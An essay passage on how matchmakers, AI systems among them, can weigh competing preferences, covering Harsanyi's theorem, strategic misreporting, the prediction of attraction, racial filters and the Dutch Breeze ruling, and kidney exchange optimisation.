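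At least 80 men in this market have no partner at any one time. If being unmatched counts as zero, the product and the minimum are both zero for every possible matching, so neither can be used to choose between matchings. Rasheed and colleagues avoid this by assuming equal numbers on each side and giving even a last choice 1 point. A real service could instead measure each man's chance of a match over a year, and give every man some chance by rotating who gets matched.

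### What Harsanyi proved

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, measured utility through gambles. Suppose Ann's favourite date counts as 1 and no date counts as 0. If she is indifferent between a certain date with Carl and a 70% chance of her favourite, then Carl's utility for her is 0.7. The theorem has three assumptions:

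1. Each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.
2. The matchmaker ranks prospects by the expected value of its own score.
3. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, the matchmaker agrees, and if someone also finds it better, the matchmaker ranks it higher.

It follows that the matchmaker's score must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

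Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove this using an example about two people and fruit, and the same steps work for dates. Suppose Ann could have a date with utility a for her, and Bob a different date with utility b for him. In a joint coin toss, heads gives both of them their dates and tails gives neither a date. In a split toss, heads gives only Ann her date and tails gives only Bob his. Each has a 50% chance of getting their own date under either toss, so both are indifferent between the two tosses, and the matchmaker must be too.

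Let V be the matchmaker's score, with V = 0 if neither gets a date. Then ½V(both) = ½V(only Ann) + ½V(only Bob), so V(both) = V(only Ann) + V(only Bob). Ann thinks her date is as good as a probability a of getting her favourite, and Bob gets nothing in either case. So V(only Ann) = a × w₁, where w₁ is the score for giving Ann alone her favourite date. By the same reasoning, V(only Bob) = b × w₂, so V(both) = w₁a + w₂b.

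The economist Peter Diamond objected to assumption 2 in 1967. If Sam and another man want the same introduction equally and only one can have it, the assumption implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply giving it to Sam. Diamond argued that the coin is fairer. The theorem also requires people to agree about probabilities, but Sam might think he and Maya have an even chance of getting on while she thinks the chance is one in twenty. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that a fixed weighted sum is the wrong aim for an AI when the people it serves hold different beliefs.

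The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen objected instead that the numbers may not measure well-being. They come from choices between gambles, so they also reflect how people feel about risk. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47, while one with 10 and one with 0 have 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but total utility is higher when well-being is shared equally.

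Harsanyi's theorem may therefore support Nash welfare rather than a plain sum of well-being. Maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. If people's attitudes to risk were logarithmic, so that they were indifferent between 2 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 1 or 4, adding their utilities would give the same ranking as multiplying their well-being. The worst-off rule doesn't fit the theorem because it violates assumption 3 by treating (4, 4, 4, 9) as no better than (4, 4, 4, 4).

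### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and choosing them requires comparing Ann's scale with Bob's. If a matchmaker gave everyone a scale from 0 to 1, a man who would mildly enjoy any date would count as much as a woman for whom the right partner would be life-changing. Using the smallest difference in pleasure each person can notice as the unit would give more weight to people who notice finer differences, which also seems arbitrary. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that such comparisons need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.

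Harsanyi replied that nobody who makes decisions for several people can avoid the comparison. A service that shows Sam to Maya acts as if his hope outweighs her annoyance, and one that hides him acts as if it doesn't. This seems right, but it doesn't show that the operator's judgement is any good.

Nash welfare avoids part of the problem, because the ranking doesn't depend on the units Bob uses. Multiplying all his utilities by ten just multiplies every product by ten. The ranking does depend on where zero is, though. If everyone in the three-policy example had 20 extra points, perhaps because single life was already good, policy 1 would have a higher product than policy 2 (396,900 against 385,641).

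Many matchmakers have only ranked lists, not utilities, and the lists don't show how strongly people feel. In the four-person case, A and B both submit the list "C, then D", although D is nearly as good as C for A and almost worthless to B. Suppose instead that A values D at 1, and that B and D value each other at 8. The stable matching now has the higher total, by 36 to 28, but everyone's list stays the same, so no rule based only on the lists can distinguish the two cases.

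*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) surveys research on the worst-case welfare loss from rules that use only ranked lists. In *The Distortion of Stable Matching*, Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis (2026) found that this loss has no limit for stable matching, even compared with the stable matching that has the highest total welfare. Ranked lists don't show whether the stable matching men prefer or the one women prefer has higher total welfare, and the difference can be arbitrarily large.

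Tossing a coin to decide which side proposes gives, on average, at least half of the highest total that any stable matching can achieve. Each side does at least as well in the matching it gets by proposing as in any other stable matching, so the totals of the two possible outcomes add up to at least the highest total, and their average is at least half of it.

Asking each person one question about how much they value a partner gives the same guarantee without a coin flip. Guaranteeing more than half requires more questions per person as the market grows. A voice AI that already interviews every user could ask them with little extra effort, but this works only if people answer honestly.

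### Learning from people who may exaggerate

In the four-person case, suppose the matchmaker asks for scores from 0 to 10 and maximises their sum. A is due to be paired with D, and C with B, but A and C would prefer each other. If A gives D a zero and C gives B a zero, the reported total for A–D and B–C falls from 36 to 18, and the matchmaker pairs A with C instead.

In an assistance game, a general model of how AI can help people, an AI acts for a person whose goals it must learn from what the person does. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to an AI that serves several people with different goals. The AI watches each of them act and tries to maximise a social welfare function, such as the sum of their utilities or the utility of the worst-off person. Each person then has a reason to mislead the AI in their own favour, which a person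 served alone does not.

They applied a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. Suppose people care little about the demonstrations compared with what the AI does afterwards, and the AI's rule involves no chance. Then honesty can be everyone's best policy only if one person dictates the result or there are just two possible results. Matching is a partial exception because people care mainly about their own partner, so deferred acceptance can be strategy-proof for the proposing side.

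Fickinger and colleagues also tested a standard learning method in a small simulated grid, where two people each showed the AI one route. When their tastes were similar, the second person did best by taking the route they liked, but when their tastes were very different, that person did better by taking a misleading route, which shifted the AI's behaviour in their favour.

As a remedy, they explored learning from choices that have real consequences for the person choosing. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, considered a vote between three options by three people. A voter who only announced a choice had a reason to lie under a third of the possible preferences. If the voter also had to live with their own choice, and cared about it as much as about the group's, this fell to a ninth. If the personal stakes are high enough, a voter always loses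 more by lying than they could gain.

This suggests that a matchmaker should trust questionnaire answers less than a decision to spend an evening with someone. Known's $15 fee may make a yes more informative for the same reason. But people lose almost nothing by rejecting a profile when plenty of others are available, so they can still exaggerate their dislikes.

Developers who train language models on human ratings have the same difficulty. Pooling many people's ratings amounts to a Borda count, in which an option gets a point for each alternative that a rater ranks below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can then gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes using medians. Someone who already wants more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more. A dating service could use a median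 to set a daily message limit that applies to everyone, but not to choose partners. Under random dictatorship, a focus of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), one person drawn at random decides. Nobody gains by lying, but everyone else's wishes are ignored after the draw.

### The right to refuse

None of these formulas protects anyone from a match they don't want. If 90 men would each gain a little from a date with Maya, their combined gains could outweigh almost any reluctance she has. The usual solution is to treat refusal as a constraint, so the matchmaker chooses the highest-scoring matching in which nobody has a partner they would refuse.

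The case for a veto is very strong in dating. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* defends a veto for copyright holders by appeal to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that moral principles are those nobody could reasonably reject. Maya would have very good reason to reject a rule that made her date someone because it would please enough other people. A veto also doesn't require comparing different people's utilities. And she may have a reason that isn't in the model's data, such as that the man once followed her home, and she shouldn't have to explain it to software to avoid being matched with him.

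The case against a veto is that it gives a whim the same force as a fear and can leave others worse off. If A refuses D in the four-person case, A gains 1 point but the best possible total falls from 36 to 22. A may claim to find D unacceptable only because that is the easiest way to get C. If many users refuse the same few people, those people may have nobody left to match with. The law also already limits the grounds on which employers and landlords may refuse people.

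Most of these problems arise because a veto blocks more than it needs to. Maya's right not to meet Sam should be absolute, but her age limit would also prevent him from ever asking. Looking at an unwanted profile takes her a few seconds, so the matchmaker has more room to weigh his interests against hers, although the seconds add up over hundreds of profiles.

Likewise, A's right to refuse D does not give A a right to C. The matchmaker could accept the refusal and still pair C with B, leaving A with nobody. The total would be 18 instead of 22, but people in A's position would have no reason to fake a refusal. However, someone who honestly couldn't bear D would also end up alone.

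## Which preferences should count

Before a matchmaker can weigh Maya's wishes against Sam's, it has to work out what her wishes are. It could go by at least four things, and each could point to a different man:

- Her stated preferences are what she tells the service. She asks for a man under 40 with a steady career, which fits Omar, a 34-year-old surgeon.
- Her revealed preferences are what her behaviour implies. Late in the evening she mostly opens the profiles of musicians, and she spends longest on Leo, a 29-year-old drummer.
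- Her reflective preferences are what she would want after careful thought. If she talked through her last three relationships with a good friend, she would realise how much she wants children, and she would pick Daniel, a 38-year-old nurse who wants them too.
- Her well-being depends on how things turn out. She would be happiest with Sam, because they would make each other laugh in a way that neither could have guessed from a profile.

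Harsanyi favoured a strong version of reflective preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), he argued that social welfare should depend on people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind. Those facts would presumably include how well Maya and Sam get on, so her true preference might be for Sam. But no dating service has those facts, and a company that claims to know what Maya would want if she were wiser can justify showing her almost anyone.

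Clicks are plentiful, but people click out of curiosity as well as desire, and stereotypes may well influence a half-second swipe more than a considered choice. A service can observe outcomes only for couples who meet. Users can check and correct their stated preferences, but they are often wrong about what they will like. They are also often wrong about their own prospects, which some operators can exploit for profit.

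It seems sensible to treat her age limit as an instruction and the rest as evidence. If the service has good reason to think the limit is too low, it can tell her how many more men would probably like her if she raised it to 45, and leave the decision to her. That gives her a reason to reflect, and the service doesn't have to guess what she would conclude.

### How well anyone can predict attraction

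In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017), the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested whether questionnaires can predict who will like whom. Two samples of speed daters, with 163 and 187 people, filled in more than 100 measures of their traits and partner preferences, went on a series of four-minute dates, and rated how much they desired each person they met.

Joel and colleagues split this desire into three parts. Suppose Sam gives the women he meets an average of 6 out of 10, and men rate Maya 2 points above the average woman. Sam's general keenness and Maya's general appeal then predict a rating of 8. If he gives her a 9, the extra point is his particular liking for her. Random forests, a machine-learning method, predicted 4% to 18% of the variation in general keenness and 7% to 27% of the variation in general appeal, but none of the variation in particular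 liking.

A matchmaker most needs to know about particular liking. If a service can predict only that Maya is popular, it has a reason to show her to everybody, which gives her more messages than she can answer and Sam little chance of a reply. The study is limited because its participants were young, they had only four minutes together, and the models had only questionnaire answers to work with. An app with photos and millions of past swipes can probably predict the next swipe much better, but a swipe is a reaction to a profile rather than to a person.

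Later studies suggest that people's stated ideals do help a little. Eastwick and colleagues (2025), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, studied 10,358 people in 43 countries. The more closely a partner's pattern of 35 traits matched someone's ideals, the more positively that person tended to evaluate the partner, with a standardised effect of 0.19, or about 4% of the variation. Part of this effect arises because nearly everyone wants someone kind and attractive. Accounting for such shared ideals reduced it to 0.11, and for single traits it averaged only 0.04. People also misjudged their own tastes. Men and especially women cared more about looks than they said, and women cared less about earning potential than they said.

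Jehan Sparks and colleagues (2020) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Negligible Evidence That People Desire Partners Who Uniquely Fit Their Ideals*. They asked more than 700 people to name the three qualities they most wanted in a partner. Participants felt more desire for people who had those qualities, but three named by a stranger predicted their desire about as well.

Ashton Anderson, Sharad Goel and colleagues (2014), in *Political Ideology and Racial Preferences in Online Dating*, analysed the behaviour of more than 250,000 Americans on one dating site. Users who said they wanted a partner of their own race were much more likely to act that way, but users who said they had no such preference also favoured their own race. A matchmaker that learns from clicks would therefore attribute to these users a racial preference they said they did not have.

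Predicting whether a couple will last is a different task, and much of the useful information becomes available only after the couple forms. Joel and colleagues (2020) pooled data on 11,196 couples in *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality*. People's judgements of the relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was, predicted up to 45% of the variation in relationship quality at the start of the studies, while their individual traits predicted up to 21%.

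### Preferences drawn from conversation

A language model can take in answers that a form has no box for. The teacher who used Singapore's FirstDate, for example, would date someone of another religion but not convert, and could have told a model so. One way to use such answers is to turn the text into a long list of numbers and compare it with other people's lists, as the Dutch dating app Breeze does with its users' profiles. Another way is to give the model a person's description and ask it to score each option on that person's behalf.

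*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) tested scoring of this kind on 781 workers from Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. The workers wrote a short paragraph about which tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them. They then ranked 50 sample tasks, which paid $10 to $20 an hour and took 5 to 45 minutes. Each worker then applied for one task, knowing that if several people chose the same one, only one of them, picked at random, would get it.

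The language model turned each paragraph into utilities by estimating how the worker would respond to the kind of gambles Harsanyi used. The worker's top-ranked task had a utility of 1, and the task the model rated the worst fit had a utility of 0.

Checking the model against the workers' own rankings was difficult because the workers hadn't finished ranking. Fully sorting 50 randomly ordered tasks takes about 39 moves on average, but the workers' final lists were only about 19 moves from the random starting order. They had mostly put their favourites at the top and left the middle as it was. MBA students did something similar, to a lesser extent, with 31 company projects, even though the ranking determined their work for a semester. The model's rankings agreed with the workers' far better than chance, and more closely for workers who had put more effort into sorting.

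The paragraphs also included information that rankings would leave out. One worker had no microphone or webcam set up. Another wanted to avoid tasks about animals after an upsetting experience, a preference that would apply to new tasks as well as the 50 on the list.

Rusak and colleagues then simulated markets of 50 workers whose tastes were either very similar or very different. They assigned tasks in three ways:

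- Under random serial dictatorship, workers take turns in random order, and each gets the best remaining task on their own ranking.
- Under the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism, everyone gets the same budget of artificial money and spends it on chances of getting particular tasks. This used the model's utilities.
- Under single applications, each worker gets the task they applied for or nothing.

Two days later, 704 of the workers came back and chose among the tasks these methods had given them, without knowing which method had produced which task. When tastes differed, about 45% chose the task from their own application and about 35% chose the one from serial dictatorship, leaving roughly 20% for the model-based method. When tastes were similar, workers chose the task from serial dictatorship most often. The share choosing the task from their application fell to about 30%, and the model-based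 method did substantially better than when tastes differed.

This is weaker support than the abstract suggests. The abstract emphasizes that workers preferred the model's matches to simpler alternatives when competition was high, but the most popular method was a simple one that used the workers' own half-sorted lists. Only the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism used the model's utilities, so the experiment can't separate the quality of those utilities from the quality of the mechanism. In the simulations, the model-based method did produce higher welfare when tastes were similar, but the researchers measured welfare with the same utilities that method used.

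The tasks also had no preferences about who did them, so dating would require a second set of estimates, for the people on the other side. One of the researchers tried something closer to this in the MBA course, where a language model scored the students on the companies' behalf, using what it inferred from profiles, and student-proposing deferred acceptance assigned the projects.

Such inferences can be quite poor when the model has little to go on. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (Fan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models rank potential spouses for simulated Chinese men and women, compared with rankings based on a real Chinese survey experiment. Agreement was scored on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. With instructions about what Chinese men and women tend to look for, three models scored 0.67 to 0.71 for men and 0.50 to 0.65 for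 women. Without the instructions, the scores were 0.29 for men and 0.40 for women. The instructions came from the same experiment as the comparison rankings, so the higher scores mainly show that the models could follow them. The lower scores suggest that a model might misjudge what a user wants if the user says very little.

### Tastes that form only on meeting

If Maya would start to like Sam only during their first conversation, no interview beforehand can reveal that preference. A matching that is stable under everyone's current preferences could become unstable as soon as people meet. The service would also be influencing Maya's tastes, because it chooses whom she meets.

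Fan and colleagues studied a market in which people start without complete rankings of potential partners. They simulated 50 men and 50 women, each with an age, income, education, family background, housing status and level of attractiveness. On its turn, each agent sees up to 25 random people of the other sex, and a language model scores how much the agent likes each of them. The agent then proposes to someone it prefers to its current partner, taking into account how likely it thinks that person is to accept. It updates this estimate after each answer. Couples can break up for a better offer until their match becomes permanent.

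The final partners gave each other an average score of 56.0 out of 100, compared with 54.9 under deferred acceptance with complete rankings. But the process left an average of 16 blocking pairs and took about 16,600 proposals instead of 873. Agents that ignored the chance of being accepted did almost as well, at 55.9, so learning who would reciprocate explains little of the gain. Prior experience didn't help much either. When the researchers gave one man at a time a model trained in earlier simulations, 11 of the 50 men got a better partner, 13 got a worse one and 26 saw no change.

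The simulation shows that a market can work reasonably well when people discover their preferences as they go, but it doesn't show how tastes form. Each score depends on two fixed profiles and a set of instructions, and a meeting reveals the score without changing it. An agent can't find a profile dull and then come to like the person when they meet, so the simulation leaves out one person's particular liking for another, which Joel and colleagues could not predict.

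If that liking really is so hard to predict, a matchmaker should probably spend less effort on longer questionnaires and more on making first meetings short and cheap. It should also introduce users to some people its model rates as middling matches, to find out where the model is wrong.

### Excluding people by race, disability, age or religion

Maya's age limit rules Sam out for something he can't change. Other daters rule people out by race, disability or religion. Employers and landlords mostly aren't allowed to do this, but daters are, and their reasons vary widely. Someone may want a partner of the same religion so that they can raise children in it. A Black woman may prefer Black men because she is tired of explaining racism on dates, while a white man may avoid Black women out of contempt. Someone who rules out wheelchair users may be wrong about what life with one is like. The software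 can't distinguish between these reasons from the filter alone.

In his 1977 article, Harsanyi said that preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice shouldn't count at all. He argued that the reason to satisfy other people's preferences is goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards one person can't require helping that person to hurt another. This excludes fewer dating preferences than it might seem to. A man's wish to humiliate the women he rejects doesn't count, but Maya's wish not to go out with Sam does, because she bears him no ill will.

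In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a different distinction, between personal preferences, which are about what someone gets, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a mixed-race couple would gain 4 points each from meeting, and ten other users would each lose 1 point because they dislike the idea. A plain sum gives 8 − 10 = −2, so the matchmaker keeps the couple apart. Dworkin objected that counting external preferences gives the ten objectors influence twice, once over their own dates and once over someone else's. Without those preferences, the total is 8, and the matchmaker introduces the couple.

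A racial filter is harder, because it concerns the user's own dates. Dworkin considered a similar case, a white law student who wants white classmates. This preference is personal, since it is about the student's own company, but it may depend on contempt for Black people, and counting it would then count the contempt too. Dworkin thought that in practice nobody could reliably separate the preference from the contempt. That is a good reason for a law school to ignore such preferences, but a weaker one for a dating service, because dating someone is much more intimate than sharing a lecture hall with them.

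Jevan Hutson, Jessie Taft and colleagues (2018) made the case for intervening in *Debiasing Desire*. They examined 25 dating apps, 17 of which let users filter others by ethnicity. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The design of an app influences whom people meet and, to some extent, whom they come to want.
2. Every design has such an influence, so an operator can't avoid the issue by leaving things as they are.
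3. Racial preferences partly reflect a history of exclusion, and many small refusals can add up to much worse prospects for a whole group.
4. An operator can reduce this effect without making anyone date anyone.
5. Operators therefore may, and probably should, do so.

Proposals to reduce racial bias on dating apps include community guidelines and not offering race as a filter. South China Morning Post's *Dating apps can do more to fight racial bias and discrimination* also reported a call to adjust algorithms so that race matters less. There is some evidence that users' behavior can change. In *The Limits of Racial Prejudice* (2013), the sociologist Kevin Lewis studied 126,134 OkCupid users and found that those who replied to a message from someone of another race then started more interracial exchanges themselves for a short time. But people who reply to such a message may already have been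 more open than those who don't.

Defenders of sexual autonomy reply that nobody has a claim to be desired, and that consent means little if people may refuse only for reasons that others approve of. Institutions also have an ugly history of trying to correct people's desires, most obviously those of gay people, and an operator that starts doing so for a good cause may later do it for worse ones. Ethnicity filters can also help minority users find each other. And if a service shows a disabled woman to men who asked not to see disabled women, she is the one who receives their rejections or abuse.

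These objections are decisive against making anyone accept a date, and strong against secretly overriding an explicit filter. They are much weaker against changing which filters an app offers or what it shows to people who stated no preference. The legal scholar Elizabeth Emens took a similar position in *Intimate Discrimination* (2009), arguing that the state should leave people's choices of partner alone but pay attention to how its own policies affect who meets whom. In *The Right to Sex* (2021), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan likewise denied that anyone is obliged to desire anyone else, but argued that people can still ask how politics shapes their desires.

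### Obeying a filter, inferring one and working against one

When Maya sets a filter, the service follows her instruction, but the operator is still responsible for offering the filter. Grindr, a dating app for gay, bisexual and transgender people, decided in 2020 to remove its ethnicity filter after years of criticism, according to Glamour South Africa's *How algorithms on dating apps are contributing to racism*. Users could still turn down anyone, but only one person at a time. Breeze has no ethnicity filter either, though it lets users filter by age, area, gender and language, plus one optional "dealbreaker" such as height, smoking or whether someone wants children.

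A service can also infer a filter that nobody asked for. A writer in Time recalled that Tinder kept showing her future husband blonde women, however many he rejected. She guessed that the algorithm had assumed white men like blondes. He could see those profiles and reject them, but a user can't see whom a wrong inference has hidden.

Inferring preferences can also turn a slight lean into total exclusion. Suppose there are 50 men near Maya, 10 of whom are Black, and she likes 40% of the Black men she sees and 50% of the others. If the service showed her five profiles a day at random, one on average would be of a Black man. If it knows only these two rates and shows her the five men she is most likely to like, she will see no Black men, and they will never learn why. Maya didn't ask for this and might be appalled by it. If she had the same slight lean against smokers, hiding them would be a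 smaller wrong, partly because smokers don't face the same exclusion elsewhere. The service could also ask her about smoking without embarrassment, whereas asking whether to hide Black men would invite a preference she may never have put into words.

A service could work against a user's pattern in two ways. It could bring Black men back up to one profile in five, which needs little justification because it only undoes the effect of the service's own ranking. Or it could show her two in five in the hope of changing her taste, which is an attempt at persuasion that she should at least know about.

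### The Breeze ruling

The dating app Breeze, founded in 2020 by graduates of Delft University of Technology, raised this issue with a regulator in 2023. It had about 30,000 active users a month. The app shows each user only a few profiles a day and has no chat. Two people who like each other arrange a date straight away and pay for it. Breeze users depend on the few profiles that the algorithm picks, whereas Tinder users can keep swiping if they dislike their suggestions.

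According to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, some users of the dating app Breeze complained in a survey that their suggested matches weren't ethnically diverse enough. Breeze then checked its app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. Its algorithm favoured profiles with a high chance of a match, most of its users were light-skinned, and the company believed that people often prefer their own ethnicity. Thomas Crul, a researcher at Breeze, wrote that the company suspected that "the learning algorithm reinforces human prejudices".

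Breeze took its suspicion to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body whose decisions resemble court judgments but aren't binding. It asked whether it could change the algorithm to promote diversity, and whether it could go further and increase dark-skinned users' chances of a match. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, set out the Institute's reasoning in its decision of 6 September 2023:

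1. Users are free to prefer people of a certain ethnicity when they choose a date.
2. Breeze is nevertheless providing a service, because it takes an active part in bringing users together. Dutch law forbids companies to discriminate in access to services, and an app that works much worse for one group gives that group less access.
3. Breeze did not discriminate directly, since its algorithm had no data on ethnicity and no access to photos.
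4. It did discriminate indirectly, which means that a practice that looked neutral put one group at a particular disadvantage. Users may have their preferences, but Breeze may not amplify them.
5. A company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and its means are appropriate and necessary. Breeze offered no justification, so it had to remove the effect.
6. Removing the effect is not positive discrimination, because it gives dark-skinned users a more equal position, not a privileged one.

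Breeze had asked for permission and was told that it had a duty.

The decision rests on little evidence. The Institute accepted Breeze's account of its algorithm, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that only a statistical analysis could establish that dark-skinned users were at a disadvantage. The Institute also didn't decide whether the discrimination was illegal. Breeze might have been able to justify it by showing that matching users is a legitimate aim and that no workable alternative would have done less harm.

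It is also unclear what counts as amplifying a preference. Maya sees five profiles a day, or 35 a week. If the app showed every man equally often, 7 of those profiles would be of Black men. If it showed each group in proportion to how often she likes its members, about 6 would be, and if it showed only her most likely matches, none would be. The last policy clearly amplifies her preference, but the Institute didn't say whether an app may reproduce it, as proportional exposure does. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider exposure in proportion to popularity a poor fit for dating, because it treats some ethnic groups as having more merit than others. Equal exposure fits better but also has problems. Users might wait longer for a match, and if members of one group find partners and leave sooner, the app will show them less without having wronged them.

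### Breeze after the ruling

Breeze then had to correct a disparity that it could hardly measure, because European data protection law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnicity. Users can consent, but those who do may not be typical. The EU's AI Act allows developers of "high-risk" systems to use such data to reduce bias, but it doesn't classify dating apps as high-risk. The conference talk *Algorithmic bias is everywhere (especially at Breeze)* (Crul, 2024) described the company's attempts to audit its algorithm without breaking privacy law.

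De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest reducing the advantage of popular users in general. This requires no ethnicity data and would remove whatever part of the disparity comes from popularity. They also mention changes outside the algorithm. For example, Breeze originally sent couples only to bars, which may have put off some Muslims, but it now lets couples choose where to go.

The Institute has continued to apply discrimination law to software, including in a 2025 decision against Meta over job advertisements. It also commissioned Eindhoven University of Technology's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), which covers how to measure and prevent algorithmic discrimination. The accompanying summary, *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), concludes that numerical fairness measures alone can neither prove nor prevent discrimination. A company therefore can't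 settle whether it discriminates just by reporting that two groups receive equal exposure.

Breeze now publishes a fairly detailed explanation of its algorithm, last updated on 18 November 2026. Users can join communities, some of which relate to a nationality or ethnicity. The algorithm ignores what a community is about and counts how many two people share, because Breeze wants to avoid introducing bias. But it also uses how often someone has liked members of a shared community, which Breeze acknowledges can still reflect preferences about ethnicity. If a user likes someone, Breeze guarantees that it will show that person the user's profile. New users mostly see profiles that are popular in general, which could preserve some of the original problem.

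Breeze has also changed how it uses photos. In 2023 it kept them from the matching algorithm, which was one of the Institute's reasons for finding no direct discrimination. The system now converts each profile's photos and text together into numbers and compares these with the profiles a user has accepted before. Those numbers could contain information about skin colour even though Breeze never asks for it, so the Institute's finding on direct discrimination may no longer apply to the app.

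## Kidney exchange, where public priorities largely replace personal taste

Breeze has to guess whom each user would like, but a kidney exchange has much less to guess because nearly every patient wants a kidney that works, and laboratory tests show which donors could provide one. Patients and their doctors can still limit which donors they will accept, and can refuse a proposed transplant. But there aren't enough kidneys, and patients' preferences don't settle who should go first, so somebody else has to decide.

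### How pairs swap donors

Many patients with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to give them a kidney, but their body would reject it. This can happen because the blood groups are incompatible. Group O donors can give to patients of any blood group, A donors to A and AB patients, B donors to B and AB patients, and AB donors only to AB patients. Even when the blood groups are compatible, the patient's antibodies can attack the kidney. Patients are "highly sensitised" if their antibodies rule out about 80% of donors or more.

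Two pairs can swap donors if each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, and three or more pairs can swap in a cycle. Surgeons operate on everyone in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. A three-way cycle therefore needs six operating rooms, and most exchanges allow no more than three pairs in a cycle.

A chain begins with an altruistic donor, who gives to a stranger without asking for a kidney in return. The stranger's donor then gives to another patient, and so on. These operations can take place months apart, because the next pair still has its donor if someone breaks the chain. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) reports that chains came to account for about 90% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange.

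Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give an example with four pairs:

| Pair | Patient's blood group | Donor's blood group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

Patients 2 and 4 both need an O kidney, and only donor 1 has one. Suppose antibodies rule out all but two combinations. In the first, donor 1 gives to patient 4 and donor 4 gives to patient 1, so two people get transplants. In the second, donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 gives to patient 3, and donor 3 gives to patient 1, so three people get transplants. Patient 1 gets a kidney either way, so the choice is between helping patient 4 and helping patients 2 and 3.

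### What the software maximises

The software lists every permitted cycle and chain. For each one, c, it adds up the weights of the transplants to get a total, w_c. It then sets x_c to 1 if it selects c and to 0 if it doesn't, so as to

maximise Σ w_c x_c, subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 over all the cycles and chains that contain any given pair or altruistic donor.

The constraint stops anyone from taking part twice. The score is a weighted sum, one of the social welfare functions described earlier, but here the operator sets the values. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the three-way cycle scores 3 and the swap scores 2. The swap scores higher only if patient 4's weight is greater than the combined weight of patients 2 and 3.

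Finding the best selection is a hard computing problem once cycles of three are allowed. *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors* (2026) describes how programmes in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe periodically solve it with integer programming, a standard method for large sets of yes-or-no choices.

Committees of doctors and policymakers usually choose the weights. In 2013 the exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) gave 200 points for a perfect tissue match, 125 for a highly sensitised patient and 75 if donor and patient were at the same hospital (Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues, 2013). The UNOS policy also considered whether the patient had once donated an organ. This criterion reflects a moral judgement that past donors deserve an organ when they need one, and has little to do with who would benefit most.

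The plain sum also ignores the chance that a planned transplant falls through, perhaps because a later test finds antibodies or the patient becomes too ill. If one transplant in a cycle fails, the whole cycle normally does. If each transplant has an independent chance q of going ahead, the expected number of transplants is 3q³ for the three-way cycle and 2q² for the swap, so the cycle is better only if q is above two-thirds. When q is 0.3, the swap yields 0.18 expected transplants and the cycle 0.08. *Failure-Aware Kidney Exchange* (Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm, 2019) therefore proposed that exchanges maximise the expected value of the plan.

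The British programme used a fixed rule to deal with the same risk. As the computer scientists David Manlove and Gregg O'Malley described it in 2015, the software first maximised the number of two-way swaps, counting a three-way cycle only if it contained a swap that could go ahead alone. It then maximised the number of transplants. With the four pairs above, this means selecting the two-way swap and treating two patients instead of three.

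### The price of fairness

In the first years of the UNOS exchange, about 60% of its patients were highly sensitised, compared with 17% of adults waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. Highly sensitised patients also wait about three times as long as others. The survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) raises the concern that software that only maximises the number of transplants could repeatedly pass over the same people.

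Giving them priority can reduce the total. Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, measured the reduction as

price of fairness = (highest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ highest possible total.

If patient 4 is the only highly sensitised patient of the four and has strict priority, the exchange selects the swap. This results in two transplants instead of three, a 33% reduction.

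They then applied a strict rule to 73 real UNOS match runs from October 2010 to August 2013. The rule first maximised the number of highly sensitised patients matched, then the total number of patients matched. On average it matched 4.09% fewer patients, or about one fewer in every two runs. About half the runs had no loss of efficiency, but in the worst run the number of matched patients fell by a third.

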